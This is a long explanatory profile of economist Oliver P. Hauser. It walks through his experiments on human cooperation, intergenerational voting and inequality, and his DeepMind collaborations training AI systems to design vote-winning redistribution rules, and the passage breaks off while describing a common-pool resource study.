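# Oliver P. Hauser: a behavioural economist's path from human cooperation to AI

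## Career: from physics and biology to economics and public policy

Oliver P. Hauser is an economist who runs experiments on how people cooperate, share and make decisions. In recent years he has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI), both using it to design rules for groups and measuring its effects. He is Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. Cambridge announced his appointment on 18 June 2026 in the school's *New appointments drive expansion of public policy teaching and research* (2026). He joined Michael Kenny, the head of the school, and Diane Coyle in its senior leadership team. His Bennett School staff page, *Prof Oliver Hauser*, also lists him as Director of AI.

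Many web pages still place him at the University of Exeter, where he worked from 2018. Harvard Kennedy School lists him as Professor of Economics at Exeter, and *Oliver P. Hauser*, his entry in the RePEc index of economists and their papers, gives Exeter as his main affiliation. Both are out of date. London Business School's *Oliver Hauser* lists him as an honorary professor at Exeter and an affiliate lecturer in organisational behaviour at London Business School.

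### From physics to the biology of cooperation

Hauser completed a BSc in physics at the University of Innsbruck in 2010 and went to Harvard to start a doctorate in the same subject. After a year he decided he did not want to spend his life as a physics professor, he told Money on the Mind, a behavioural science blog. Harvard let him sit in on lectures across the campus, including one by Martin Nowak, a professor of mathematics and biology who studies how cooperation evolves. In Pacific Standard's *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30*, a magazine profile from his doctoral years, Hauser recalled that he was drawn in when Nowak showed that people keep cooperating even when they could exploit others.

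When he joined Nowak's group, the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, his doctorate "technically switched to biology", he told Money on the Mind. His research there combined evolutionary theory and experimental economics. Harvard awarded him the PhD in 2016.

Sources differ on the subject of that degree. RePEc lists both Harvard Business School and Harvard University as the source of his final degree, which would suggest a doctorate in business or economics. This is almost certainly a mistake. His current employer lists a PhD in biology, as does DLABSS's *Oliver Hauser*, a Harvard biography from shortly after he graduated. The entry for his dissertation in Harvard's repository, Harvard University's *Hauser, Oliver*, also names Nowak, Naomi Pierce, David Haig and David Rand.

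### Why biologists and economists play the same games

Cooperation is a puzzle in both biology and economics, for much the same reason, which helps explain how a biology doctorate can lead to economics. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes cooperation as selfish replicators giving up some of their reproductive potential to help one another. Natural selection favours whoever leaves the most offspring, so the helpers should die out. In economics, the puzzle concerns money instead of offspring, since a self-interested person has no reason to pay for something that benefits other people. Hauser (2025), in an economics journal paper titled *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Nowak's definition almost unchanged, describing cooperation as paying a cost to benefit someone else.

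Researchers in both fields study this through the social dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Their standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Rand and Nowak (2013) define it in *Human cooperation* as a game in which each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to put into an account that benefits the whole group.

Suppose four players each receive an endowment, or starting sum, of 10 coins. They decide in private how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who paid in. If each player puts in either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

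| Players who put in all 10 coins | Fund after multiplication | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 64 | 16 | – |
| Three | 48 | 12 | 22 |
| Two | 32 | 8 | 18 |
| One | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| None | 0 | – | 10 |

Each player ends up with 16 coins if everyone cooperates, compared with 10 if nobody does. But a player who keeps the 10 coins while the other three pay in ends up with 22. Such a player is a free rider, someone who benefits from the shared fund while contributing little or nothing. The temptation to free ride is the same whatever the others do, because each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins, split equally among the four players. The giver gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In general, with *n* players and a multiplier *m*, the dilemma exists whenever *m* is greater than 1 and smaller than *n*.

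An evolutionary theorist treats the last two columns of the table as reproductive success and works out which strategies spread over many generations. Free riders take over in a game this simple, so the theorist asks what else cooperation needs to survive, such as whether players meet repeatedly and can return each other's help (direct reciprocity) or interact mostly with relatives. An experimental economist gives people real money and observes what they do. Rand and Nowak combined the two approaches, presenting laboratory evidence alongside each theoretical explanation.

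Hauser's dissertation, *Challenging Cooperation: Inequality, Global Commons, Future Generations*, belongs to this joint tradition. Its first chapter is about groups with unequal incomes whose members can pay to punish or reward one another. When players did not know one another's incomes, they punished the poorest members, who gave the least in absolute terms, and rewarded the richest. When players knew the incomes, they did the opposite. In a hypothetical group, a player who gives 10 coins looks twice as generous as one who gives 5, until the others learn that the first started with 40 coins and the second with 10.

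The second chapter is about large groups, where reciprocity normally weakens because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts dozens of other people. Hauser, Achim Hendriks, Rand and Nowak tested a way around this in *Think global, act local* (2016). Their participants played a public goods game in groups of 39 on average. After each round, everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person form of the social dilemma, with the two people next to them on a ring. In the main condition, players knew what those neighbours had just contributed to the large fund, and they cooperated less with neighbours who had given little. When both neighbours turned on a low contributor, that person tended to give more in the next round. Cooperation in the large group held up in this condition, including in a game with 1,000 people, but fell sharply in the control condition,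 where players did not know their neighbours' contributions. The method requires people to see what those around them contribute, which they cannot do for many real public goods.

The third chapter, on whether people will hold back today for the sake of later generations, had already appeared in *Nature* in 2014 as "Cooperating with the future".

An experiment like the one on neighbours can show cause and effect because it includes a control condition. Suppose a researcher only observed that towns where people know one another's contributions also give more to common projects. The knowledge might be responsible, but those towns might also be smaller, richer or friendlier. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the information, so both conditions have roughly equal proportions of generous and selfish people, rich and poor people, and people who differ in ways nobody thought to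 measure. Chance differences between the conditions tend to shrink as the sample grows. If the results still differ by more than chance could explain, the researcher's change caused the difference.

### Harvard Business School and Harvard Kennedy School

Hauser was already using this method outside the laboratory before he finished his doctorate. He worked with the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, then known as the government's "Nudge Unit", and with faculty at Harvard Business School. In *How to Design (and Analyze) a Business Experiment*, Hauser and Luca (2015) set out seven steps for managers who want to run randomised trials in their own organisations. They drew on their work with organisations including the review site Yelp and the UK government, and warned that they had seen too many companies run such trials incorrectly.

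In Guatemala, Hauser and four co-authors tested short messages shown to taxpayers just before they filed a return online. Some taxpayers had to declare that they would be honest; others read about penalties or about what taxes pay for. The trial covered 627,242 taxpayers and more than 3.2 million declarations over four months, and none of the messages changed the average amount of tax declared. With a sample that large, chance is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect. The team published the null result in 2017.

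Hauser told Money on the Mind that after his PhD he held two postdoctoral fellowships, one with Michael Norton at Harvard Business School and one with Iris Bohnet at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. He also had a part-time postdoctoral post in data science at Yelp. He told Bleizeffer, for *2024 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors* (2024), that he had come across Norton's research on how people misjudge inequality and, since the business school was a short walk away, asked for a meeting.

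The exact dates of the business school fellowship are unclear. It began after the doctorate, and he was using a business school address in 2017. DLABSS lists him in this period as a research fellow of Harvard University who worked at both schools, so the two fellowships probably overlapped. VCEE, an experimental economics centre at the University of Vienna with which he is affiliated, lists him as a senior research fellow at the Kennedy School from 2017 to 2020. If those dates are right, the Kennedy School fellowship overlapped with roughly his first two years at Exeter.

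The clearest product of the business school period is a review of research on what people believe about inequality. Hauser and Norton (2017), in *(Mis)perceptions of Inequality*, found that people in the United States and Britain tend to think their country is more equal than it is. People in France and Germany tend to think theirs is less equal than it is, and Norwegians are about right. These results depend partly on how the survey asks the question. The beliefs matter because support for redistribution is correlated with perceived rather than actual inequality. Correcting people's beliefs also changes their support, often in a self-serving way. In a study in Argentina, people who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought became more supportive of redistribution. In a Swedish study, people who learned that they were richer than they had thought wanted less of it.

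This was close to the first chapter of the dissertation, in which a group's choice of whom to punish depended on its knowledge of incomes. A journal published that research in 2021 as "Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich", with Nowak and Norton among the authors.

### Exeter

Hauser joined Exeter's economics department in 2018. He was a Senior Lecturer in November 2021, according to *AAL_37 Alumni AudioLab with Oliver Hauser* (2021) by OeAD, the Austrian agency that had managed one of his student scholarships. Coursalytics' *Oliver Hauser*, an undated copy of an Exeter biography, lists him as an Associate Professor. British universities often use the two titles for the same rank, so the difference may not reflect a promotion. He became a full professor in 2023, according to VCEE.

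He also led the behavioural and experimental data science theme at Exeter's Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, and later became the institute's interim co-director. Sources differ on his next title. Harvard Kennedy School and VCEE list him as deputy director, while *Prof. Oliver Hauser*, a speaker biography from CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, lists him as assistant director. Under either title, he held a senior role in an AI institute well before Cambridge made him Director of AI.

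He continued his evolutionary work after moving to an economics department. "Social dilemmas among unequals", which he published in *Nature* in 2019 with Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak, combines a mathematical model with a behavioural experiment. Earlier models of direct reciprocity had mostly assumed that all players were alike. In this model, players can differ in their endowments, in how much they benefit from the public good, and in productivity, which is how much each coin they contribute is worth to the group. Extreme inequality makes cooperation impossible in the model, but when players differ in productivity, some inequality of endowments can be necessary for cooperation to last. The experiment supported this. Groups did best when the more productive players also had the larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had them.

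This finding is awkward for anyone who wants both equality and efficiency, because the unequal split in these games produced the most for the group as a whole. Hauser later worked with the AI company DeepMind on how to share the proceeds among unequal players.

### Experiments in the workplace

The largest project of his Exeter years was BIG IDEAs, short for Behavioural Insights: Gender, Inclusivity, Diversity, Equality and Access. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for it through a Future Leaders Fellowship, and he described it as a seven-year programme. The project designs remedies for workplace bias and tests them in randomised trials inside large organisations. One partner, the recruitment technology firm MeVitae, hides details in job applications that might trigger bias. MeVitae's *Exeter project* presents the collaboration as a way to find out which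 details to hide without putting the best candidates at a disadvantage.

The best-known result from his research on workplaces concerns diversity training, which has a poor record of changing what people do. Hauser and his co-authors, including Bohnet, published "Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring" in *Science* in January 2025. Together with a large technology company, his team wrote a short training session and gave it to hiring managers just before they were due to choose a candidate. The people they then hired were more diverse in both gender and nationality. This timing gave managers little chance to forget the training, as they might if they had taken it months before a vacancy came up. The researchers measured who got the job, which is stronger evidence than how managers felt about the course. Still, this was one company, and a firm that volunteers to help design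 such training may be more receptive to it than most.

In another field study, he and his colleagues worked with a large US charity to give unconditional cash to low-income households. The money met some of the families' needs, but he told Bleizeffer that it may also have lowered their well-being by making clear how much they still could not afford.

Hauser also began using machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, as a tool for experiments. An ordinary trial measures the average effect of a treatment, which can hide differences between people. A message that works well on a few people and annoys the rest may seem to do nothing. Hauser told Money on the Mind that he expected AI to help researchers predict for whom a treatment would work. He had already co-written a 2020 paper, with ZhiMin Xiao and others, on estimating individual effects from trials in education. In 2025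 he published "Catch me if you can" with M. Greene and K. DeCelles in *Behavioural Public Policy*, on combining machine learning with behavioural interventions to reduce unethical behaviour.

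## Voting and future generations: the 2014 Nature experiment

Most explanations of cooperation depend on some kind of return. Someone who receives help today can repay it tomorrow, and the players in Hauser's neighbour experiment could retaliate against a person who gave too little. Later generations cannot punish an earlier one for overfishing a sea or repay it for holding back, so a purely self-interested generation would leave them nothing.

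For the 2014 paper *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand, Nowak and Alexander Peysakhovich designed an experiment to find out whether people hold back anyway, and which rules help them do so. The paper became the third chapter of Hauser's dissertation.

### The Intergenerational Goods Game

Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units. Each can take between 0 and 20 units, which they keep as money. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next generation of five new players. If they take more than 50, every later generation gets an empty pool. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

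An equal, sustainable share is 10 units each. The researchers called players who took 10 or fewer cooperators, and those who took more defectors.

The generations earn more in total if each one limits what it takes. Let *T* be the most a generation can take without emptying the pool, and δ the chance that another generation follows. If every generation takes *T*, together they earn *T*/(1 − δ) on average, which here is 50/0.2, or 250 units. A generation that takes everything gets 100 units and leaves nothing for later generations. But the players who hold back get none of the gain. A player who takes 20 units earns 10 more than a player who takes 10, whatever the other four do. In an ordinary public goods game, by contrast, players benefit when others in their own group contribute.

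The participants were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They received $0.50 for taking part and could earn up to $1 more in the game, so a cooperator gave up roughly 50 cents. The researchers recruited the generations one after another and told each new group whether the previous one had left a full pool. The "future people" were therefore real strangers who lost money if their predecessors took too much. About 3,000 people took part in seven versions of the game, each with 20 pools.

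In the first version, each player chose how much to take. Of those who had a choice, 68% cooperated, yet the pools collapsed almost at once. Eighteen games continued to a second generation, but only 4 of them still had a full pool. That number fell to 2 in the third generation and 0 in the fourth. Of the 480 people recruited for these games, 350 found the pool already empty.

One defector was enough to cause this. If four players take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60. In a 2014 Harvard press release, *Study suggests voting may be key to cooperation with future generations*, Nowak described this as the typical pattern.

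### Why the vote worked

In the second version, each player proposed an amount for everyone to take. All five then took the median proposal, the middle one by size. All 20 pools stayed full throughout their games, one of which lasted 12 generations.

Suppose three players want 10 units each and two want 20. If they choose freely, they take 70 units and destroy the pool. If they vote, the median proposal is 10, so each player gets 10 units, the group takes 50 and the pool refills. Using the average proposal, 14, would bring the total back to 70. Rand said in the press release that the median also lets players vote for what they really want, whereas with an average, players who expect a greedy vote have to ask for less than they want to offset it.

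Economists already knew that median voting can solve an ordinary public goods game, even among selfish people. The vote commits everyone to the same contribution, so nobody can free ride, and each player earns most when all contribute fully. That reasoning fails in the intergenerational game, where a selfish player votes to take 20 and a group of selfish players would therefore always empty the pool. The result thus depends on the participants' preferences as well as the voting rule.

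Voting also raised the share of cooperators from 68% to 88%. The gap was already there in the first generation, before anyone could have learned from earlier results. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to do so. Under free choice, a conditional cooperator who cares about the future has to trust all four of the other players, because a single defector can make the sacrifice pointless. Under the vote, two other like-minded players are enough, and nobody can end up with less than the rest of the group.

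A rough calculation separates the two effects. Assume that every player wants either 10 or 20 units and that chance decides who plays with whom:

| Rule and share of cooperators | Chance that a full pool survives one generation | Chance that it survives 15 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, 68% | 15% | Almost zero |
| Median vote, 68% | 81% | 4% |
| Median vote, 88% | 99% | 81% |

The voting rule alone makes a large difference within one generation, but a pool that faces a one-in-five risk in each generation does not last long, so long-term survival also needs the extra cooperators. The last figure is close to the 84% that Hauser and colleagues obtained by simulating 10,000 pools from their participants' decisions.

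Reassurance may not be the only reason more players cooperated when they voted. Under free choice, a player who takes 10 units instead of 20 always gives up 10 units. A player who votes for 10 gives up units only if that vote changes the median, so a generous player can expect to lose less in a vote. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In a blog post also titled *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser and Rand left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

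### When the vote does not bind everyone

If the vote works by restraining defectors and reassuring cooperators, it should fail when some players can ignore it. The researchers tested this with a partial vote, in which three of the five players had to take the median of their own three proposals. The other two did not learn the result and could take what they liked. Even if the three voters take 10 units each, the total reaches 60 if one of the other two takes 10 and the other takes 20.

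In the first generation, 70% of groups left a full pool. Across all generations, only 32% did, compared with 6% under free choice and 100% under the full vote. In the simulations, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations.

The partial vote was also harder to understand. Only 52% of people passed the quiz on its rules, against 67% in the other versions, so its players might have been unusually able, and this could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore made participants in the other versions pass the partial-vote quiz too, which narrowed the gap in pass rates to 49% against 54%.

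The researchers compared partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, which they said had little power because it was only partially binding. The comparison makes the main result less hopeful for climate policy. A reader commented on Hauser and Rand's blog post that there is no world government to make every country accept a vote. In the experiment, the researchers' software enforced the result at no cost. Countries would first have to agree to create such an authority, which is itself a social dilemma.

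### Testing the claim

Voting protects the future only if most voters are willing to make sacrifices for it. Putterman (2014) stated this condition in the title of his commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, *A caring majority secures the future*. In Hauser's experiment most people were willing, but the sacrifice was small. If only 40% of people were willing, about 32% of random groups of five would have a cooperative majority, but a random electorate of millions would almost never have one.

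The researchers made cooperation less attractive in four further versions of the vote. Two lowered the chance of another generation, to 70% and 60%, and two lowered the amount a group could safely take, to 40 units and 30. Groups still left a full pool between 71% and 94% of the time. Cutting the expected number of generations from 5 to 2.5 lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points, while raising each player's sacrifice from 10 units to 14 lowered it by about 29.

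Hauser and colleagues call their game "a great simplification". Real generations overlap, and governments can borrow money that later taxpayers must repay. Future people may be richer than people today, or have technology that repairs some of the damage. They are also our descendants, which could make people more generous than the players were to strangers online.

The paper's evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, and differences in democracy accounted for 36% of the variation in scores. But two of the index's three parts measure how secure and affordable a country's energy is, which benefits people alive now. When the researchers controlled for national income, literacy, corruption and other factors, the estimated link with the whole index shrank by almost two-thirds but remained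 statistically significant. The link with the environmental part alone did not shrink. However, the researchers did not control for many other differences between democracies and other countries, and they describe the analysis as "correlational, not causal".

### Replication and later experiments

The main experimental result has held up well. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. Their replication of Hauser's study compared free choice with voting in the first generation only. It used 110 people in 22 groups, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original.

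The replicators measured the effect as a correlation between the rule and the pool's survival, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.832 in the replication and 0.816 in the original study. Only 13 of the 21 studies replicated, and the average effect was less than half its original size. Hauser's was one of two studies whose effect was at least as large as before.

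One of the failures was another cooperation experiment on Mechanical Turk, whose authors included Rand and Nowak. They suggested that workers on the site had become more experienced with economic games. If so, that experience did not weaken the voting result. However, the replication did not cover later generations or the partial vote. *Cooperating with the future*, FORRT's entry on the study in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

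In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested a different remedy in the same kind of game by letting players punish members of their own generation. They report that this doubled the rate of sustainable outcomes, but the last group in a line still rarely benefited from earlier restraint. Unlike a binding vote, punishment leaves each player free to take too much and accept the penalty.

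Hauser returned to the game to relax one of its least realistic assumptions, that everyone knows exactly how much the group can safely take. Nobody knows precisely how much warming or species loss would trigger a collapse, and such ambiguity usually reduces cooperation. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) found that voting still sustained cooperation.

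### Unequal players

The five players in the voting game had the same options and the same influence on the pool. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out when direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation between players who differ.

In their public goods game, each player *i* has an endowment *e*ᵢ and a productivity *r*ᵢ, the number by which the experimenter multiplies that player's contributions. All *n* players share the resulting fund equally. Here δ is the chance that the same players meet for another round. Everyone can keep contributing everything only if, for each player *i* with an endowment:

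δ × (sum of *r* × *e* for all the other players) / *n* ≥ (1 − *r*ᵢ/*n*) × *e*ᵢ

The right-hand side is what the player gains by keeping the whole endowment this round. The left-hand side is the future benefit from the others' contributions, which the player would lose if they stopped contributing. The condition comes from a strategy called Grim, in which a player contributes until someone fails to and then never contributes again. Hauser and his coauthors proved that if Grim cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can.

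If two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the first gets back 0.95 of each token they contribute and loses 0.05, while the second gets back 0.65 and loses 0.35. The less productive player is therefore more tempted to free ride. Giving that player a smaller endowment reduces what they can gain from free riding, and giving their partner a larger endowment increases what they stand to lose.

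The researchers tested five combinations of endowment and productivity. The last two columns of this table apply their formulas to each:

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest chance of another round that allows full cooperation | Total payoff if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 160 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 160 |
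| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 160 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 175 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | 145 |

Grim is too harsh for real people, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. The researchers therefore also simulated players who make occasional errors and gradually switch to strategies that earn more. Cooperation in these simulations relied on a more forgiving strategy, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which stops contributing for one round after a lapse and then starts again. That punishment is too mild when only endowments differ, because the richer player gains 15 tokens by keeping all 75 and loses only 5 in the next round. Cooperation failed in the simulations under unequal endowments and under misaligned inequality.

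For the experiment, the researchers recruited 436 people and paired them for at least 20 rounds. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity.

The players' choices may explain why aligned pairs did best and misaligned pairs struggled. Under aligned inequality, most richer players matched the share that their partner gave, so they gave everything if the poorer player did. Under misaligned inequality, many matched only the number of tokens. In 12.4% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer player gave 25 out of 75. In his dissertation, Hauser had found that people judge generosity differently once they know one another's incomes. The players in this experiment knew each other's incomes but still did not settle on one standard.

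The paper's case for inequality concerns only what players start with, and dividing the fund equally can undo that difference. If both players contribute everything under aligned inequality, each finishes with 87.5 tokens, compared with 80 when their endowments are equal. Real pairs did not reach that point, and the richer player earned more, but the poorer player still earned about as much as players with equal endowments and unequal productivity.

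To use this finding, policymakers would need to know how productive each person is, and the authors warn that such knowledge is often imperfect. Hilbe told Nautilus, in *How the Rich Imperil Cooperation*, that solving a simple model like theirs does not solve climate change.

In all five treatments, the players shared the fund equally, regardless of how much each had contributed. Hauser's later work with DeepMind used players' votes to train an AI system to design the sharing rule.

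## Redistribution rules designed by AI: the work with DeepMind

A group can split a fund equally, or it can pay members according to how much they put in or how much they gave up relative to what they had. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find a sharing rule that most players would vote for. Economists call such a rule a mechanism because it sets what each player gets based on what the players did.

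Raphael Koster and Jan Balaguer of Google's DeepMind were the joint first authors. Hauser was one of eleven authors and the only one without a post at DeepMind. The article's PDF, which also circulates online as Koster and Balaguer (2022), *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms*, ends with a contribution statement. It lists Hauser and seven others jointly under conceptualisation, formal analysis, investigation and writing. He therefore helped to plan and carry out the research, but the statement does not show which ideas were his. He does not appear to have published an account of how the collaboration began.

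The subject was close to Hauser's earlier work. The experiment was a public goods game with unequal endowments, and the team thanked Hilbe, his co-author on "Social dilemmas among unequals", for feedback on possible rules.

The team presented the study as a new approach to value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want. This is difficult partly because people want different things, and a researcher who builds one idea of fairness into a system imposes it on everyone who disagrees. Koster and his colleagues instead trained their system to win votes, whatever the voters' idea of fairness was, and called the method "Democratic AI".

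### Three ways to share the fund

The game had four players and a multiplier of 1.6. One player, the rich one, received 10 coins in every round. The other three received equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. The most unequal split, 10, 2, 2 and 2, has a Gini coefficient of 0.38, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). The authors compared this level of inequality to Russia's.

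Suppose that in such a group the rich player contributes 5 coins and each of the others contributes both of theirs. The 11 coins become 17.6. The team compared three established ways of sharing them, which it named after positions in political philosophy:

| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
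| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Shares by amount contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Shares by fraction of endowment contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Sharing the coins equally leaves the social dilemma in place. Sharing them in proportion to what each player contributes removes it, since everyone gets back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in, but the rich player stays far ahead.

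Sharing by fraction treats the poorer players as more generous because they gave everything they had. But it gives the rich player no reason to contribute. If the others give all their coins, the rich player ends the round with 10 coins after contributing nothing, 7.5 after contributing 5, and 6.4 after contributing all 10.

The results of the first experiment, with 756 people, fit this arithmetic. Contributions fell over ten rounds under equal shares and rose under sharing by amount. Under sharing by fraction, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. The rich player also gave less when the others were poorer. A popular rule therefore has to favour the poorer majority without discouraging the player who can contribute most.

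### Training a rule to win votes

Training an AI system directly on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team trained it on imitations of them:

1. The researchers recorded people playing the game under a variety of rules, and collected about 4,000 players' records.
2. They trained virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people played. Each network received every player's endowment, last contribution and last payout, and predicted how many coins one player would contribute next. It had a memory, so earlier rounds could affect the prediction.
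3. They gave the virtual players a way of voting, based on what best predicted real votes in the pilot games.
4. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The score was the number of votes that the AI's rule won from the virtual players against a rival rule.
5. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added those records to the training data and repeated the process.

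For the third step, the researchers divided a player's payout in each round by that player's endowment and added up the results over the game. If the totals under rules A and B are *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ, the chance that a virtual player votes for A is:

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ)))

This formula favours redistribution because an extra coin adds 0.5 to the total of a player with an endowment of 2, but only 0.1 to that of a player with 10. There are also three poorer players for each rich one. A system that maximises these votes is therefore likely to pay the poorer players well, but only a test on real people could show whether they would agree.

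The fourth step needed a strong rival. The team built a family of rules with two adjustable settings, *v* and *w*, in which player *i* receives:

*v* × *r*(*C*/*P*)[*w*ρᵢ + (1 − *w*)ρ̄] + (1 − *v*) × *r*[*wc*ᵢ + (1 − *w*)*c̄*]

Here *r* is the multiplier, *c*ᵢ is the player's contribution and ρᵢ is that contribution as a fraction of the player's endowment. *C* and *P* are the group's totals of these two quantities, and the bars mark the averages for the other three players. The setting *v* determines how far fractions count instead of amounts, and *w* determines how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution. Sharing by amount is *v* = 0 and *w* = 1, sharing by fraction is *v* = 1 and *w* = 1, and equal sharing is *w* = 1/4. Sharing by fraction was the strongest rule in the family in a simulated tournament, so the researchers used it as the opponent in training.

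The trained network uses the endowments and contributions in the current round to set each player's share of the fund. The team deliberately gave it no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to describe. Like sharing by fraction, it rewards players for what they give relative to what they have, but it returns almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half of their endowment. The rich player in the example, who gave 5 coins out of 10, is close to that point.

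### How people voted

In the later experiments, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to learn them from their payouts. They then voted on which one to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote against their real preference.

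The last two columns of this table add up the vote counts in the PDF's charts, leaving out groups in which everyone received 10 coins:

| Rival to the AI's rule | All votes for the AI's rule | Rich players who chose it | Poorer players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66.2%) | 44% | 72% |
| Shares by amount | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 22% | 77% |
| Shares by fraction | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) | 56% | 50% |
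| AI rule trained on selfish players | 421 of 736 (57.2%) | 71% | 56% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 45% | 69% |

The charts show only 716 votes in the contest with sharing by amount, not 740, which would raise the AI's share there to 62.8%.

Sharing by fraction was the hardest rule to beat, and most of the AI's lead over it came from groups in which everyone had equal endowments. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the vote in those groups, but only about 52% across the unequal ones. Sharing by fraction and sharing by amount are the same rule when endowments are equal, so this part of the lead did not come from helping poorer players. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*. In the equal groups, the AI's rule paid generous players more than their contributions had earned, which presumably taught people sooner that contributing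 was worthwhile.

In the most unequal groups, players did not reliably prefer the AI's rule to sharing by fraction. About 45% of the poorer players and 61% of the rich players chose the AI's rule in the two most unequal conditions, according to the counts in Koster and Balaguer. The University of Exeter's press release, *'Democratic AI' makes more favoured economic policy decisions* (2022), described the AI's rule as more popular than any human-designed system. This is true of the overall totals but not of the most unequal groups, where redistribution mattered most.

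The third experiment tested whether the system needed data from real people. The researchers trained a second AI rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups, this rule paid almost everything to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. With equal endowments, voters had no clear preference between the two AI rules. The human data therefore seem to have mattered when players started out unequal, because people reacted to inequality differently from the simulated players.

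For the fourth experiment, the team trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. These referees could take a player's past behaviour into account, which the AI's rule could not, but they still won fewer votes. They were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had.

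The contest was uneven in other ways. The AI's rule was trained on about ten million simulated games, and the researchers tested the referees on only one set of endowments (10, 4, 4 and 4). But Koster and colleagues argue that the referees had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. The players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers acknowledge that some might have preferred a person had they known.

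### The tyranny of the majority

A system that maximises votes can win by serving the majority at the minority's expense. This is a real concern here, because only 22% of rich players preferred the AI's rule to sharing by amount, and the three poorer players in each group could outvote them.

The authors raise this objection. They reply that it is less serious in their game because the majority that gains is the group that started with less, and disadvantaged people also outnumber advantaged ones in real income distributions. They accept that the method could harm minorities if people used it more generally. They suggest changing the system's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do, but they did not test this.

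The rule trained on selfish players favoured the majority so heavily that the rich player stopped contributing, and the rule lost the vote. Exploitation in this game therefore has some limit, but only because the other players needed the rich player's 10 coins. A minority with little to contribute could not protect itself by withholding contributions, and in many real disputes the minority is the poorer side.

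The authors also reject "AI government", in which AI systems would make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives could adopt or refuse. Hauser took a similar view in the press release, where he called the approach "only a prototype" and stressed that people remain involved because the system learns from their votes.

### A pool that can run dry

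The fund in the 2022 study started afresh in every round, so a bad round did no lasting damage, but in Hauser's experiment on future generations, one greedy generation could empty the pool for good. A second study with DeepMind, which Hauser also co-authored, combined the two ideas. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Communications*. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had posted a preprint under almost the same title the previous April.

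Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round, a "manager", which is either a fixed rule or an AI system, offers each of them part of the pool. A player keeps some of the offer and returns the rest, which then grows by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it reaches zero. The pool stays full if everyone keeps no more than 29% of their offer, because the remaining 71% grows back to the original amount. If the manager offers 50 units to each player and one of them keeps all 50 while the others keep 29%, the pool falls to 150.

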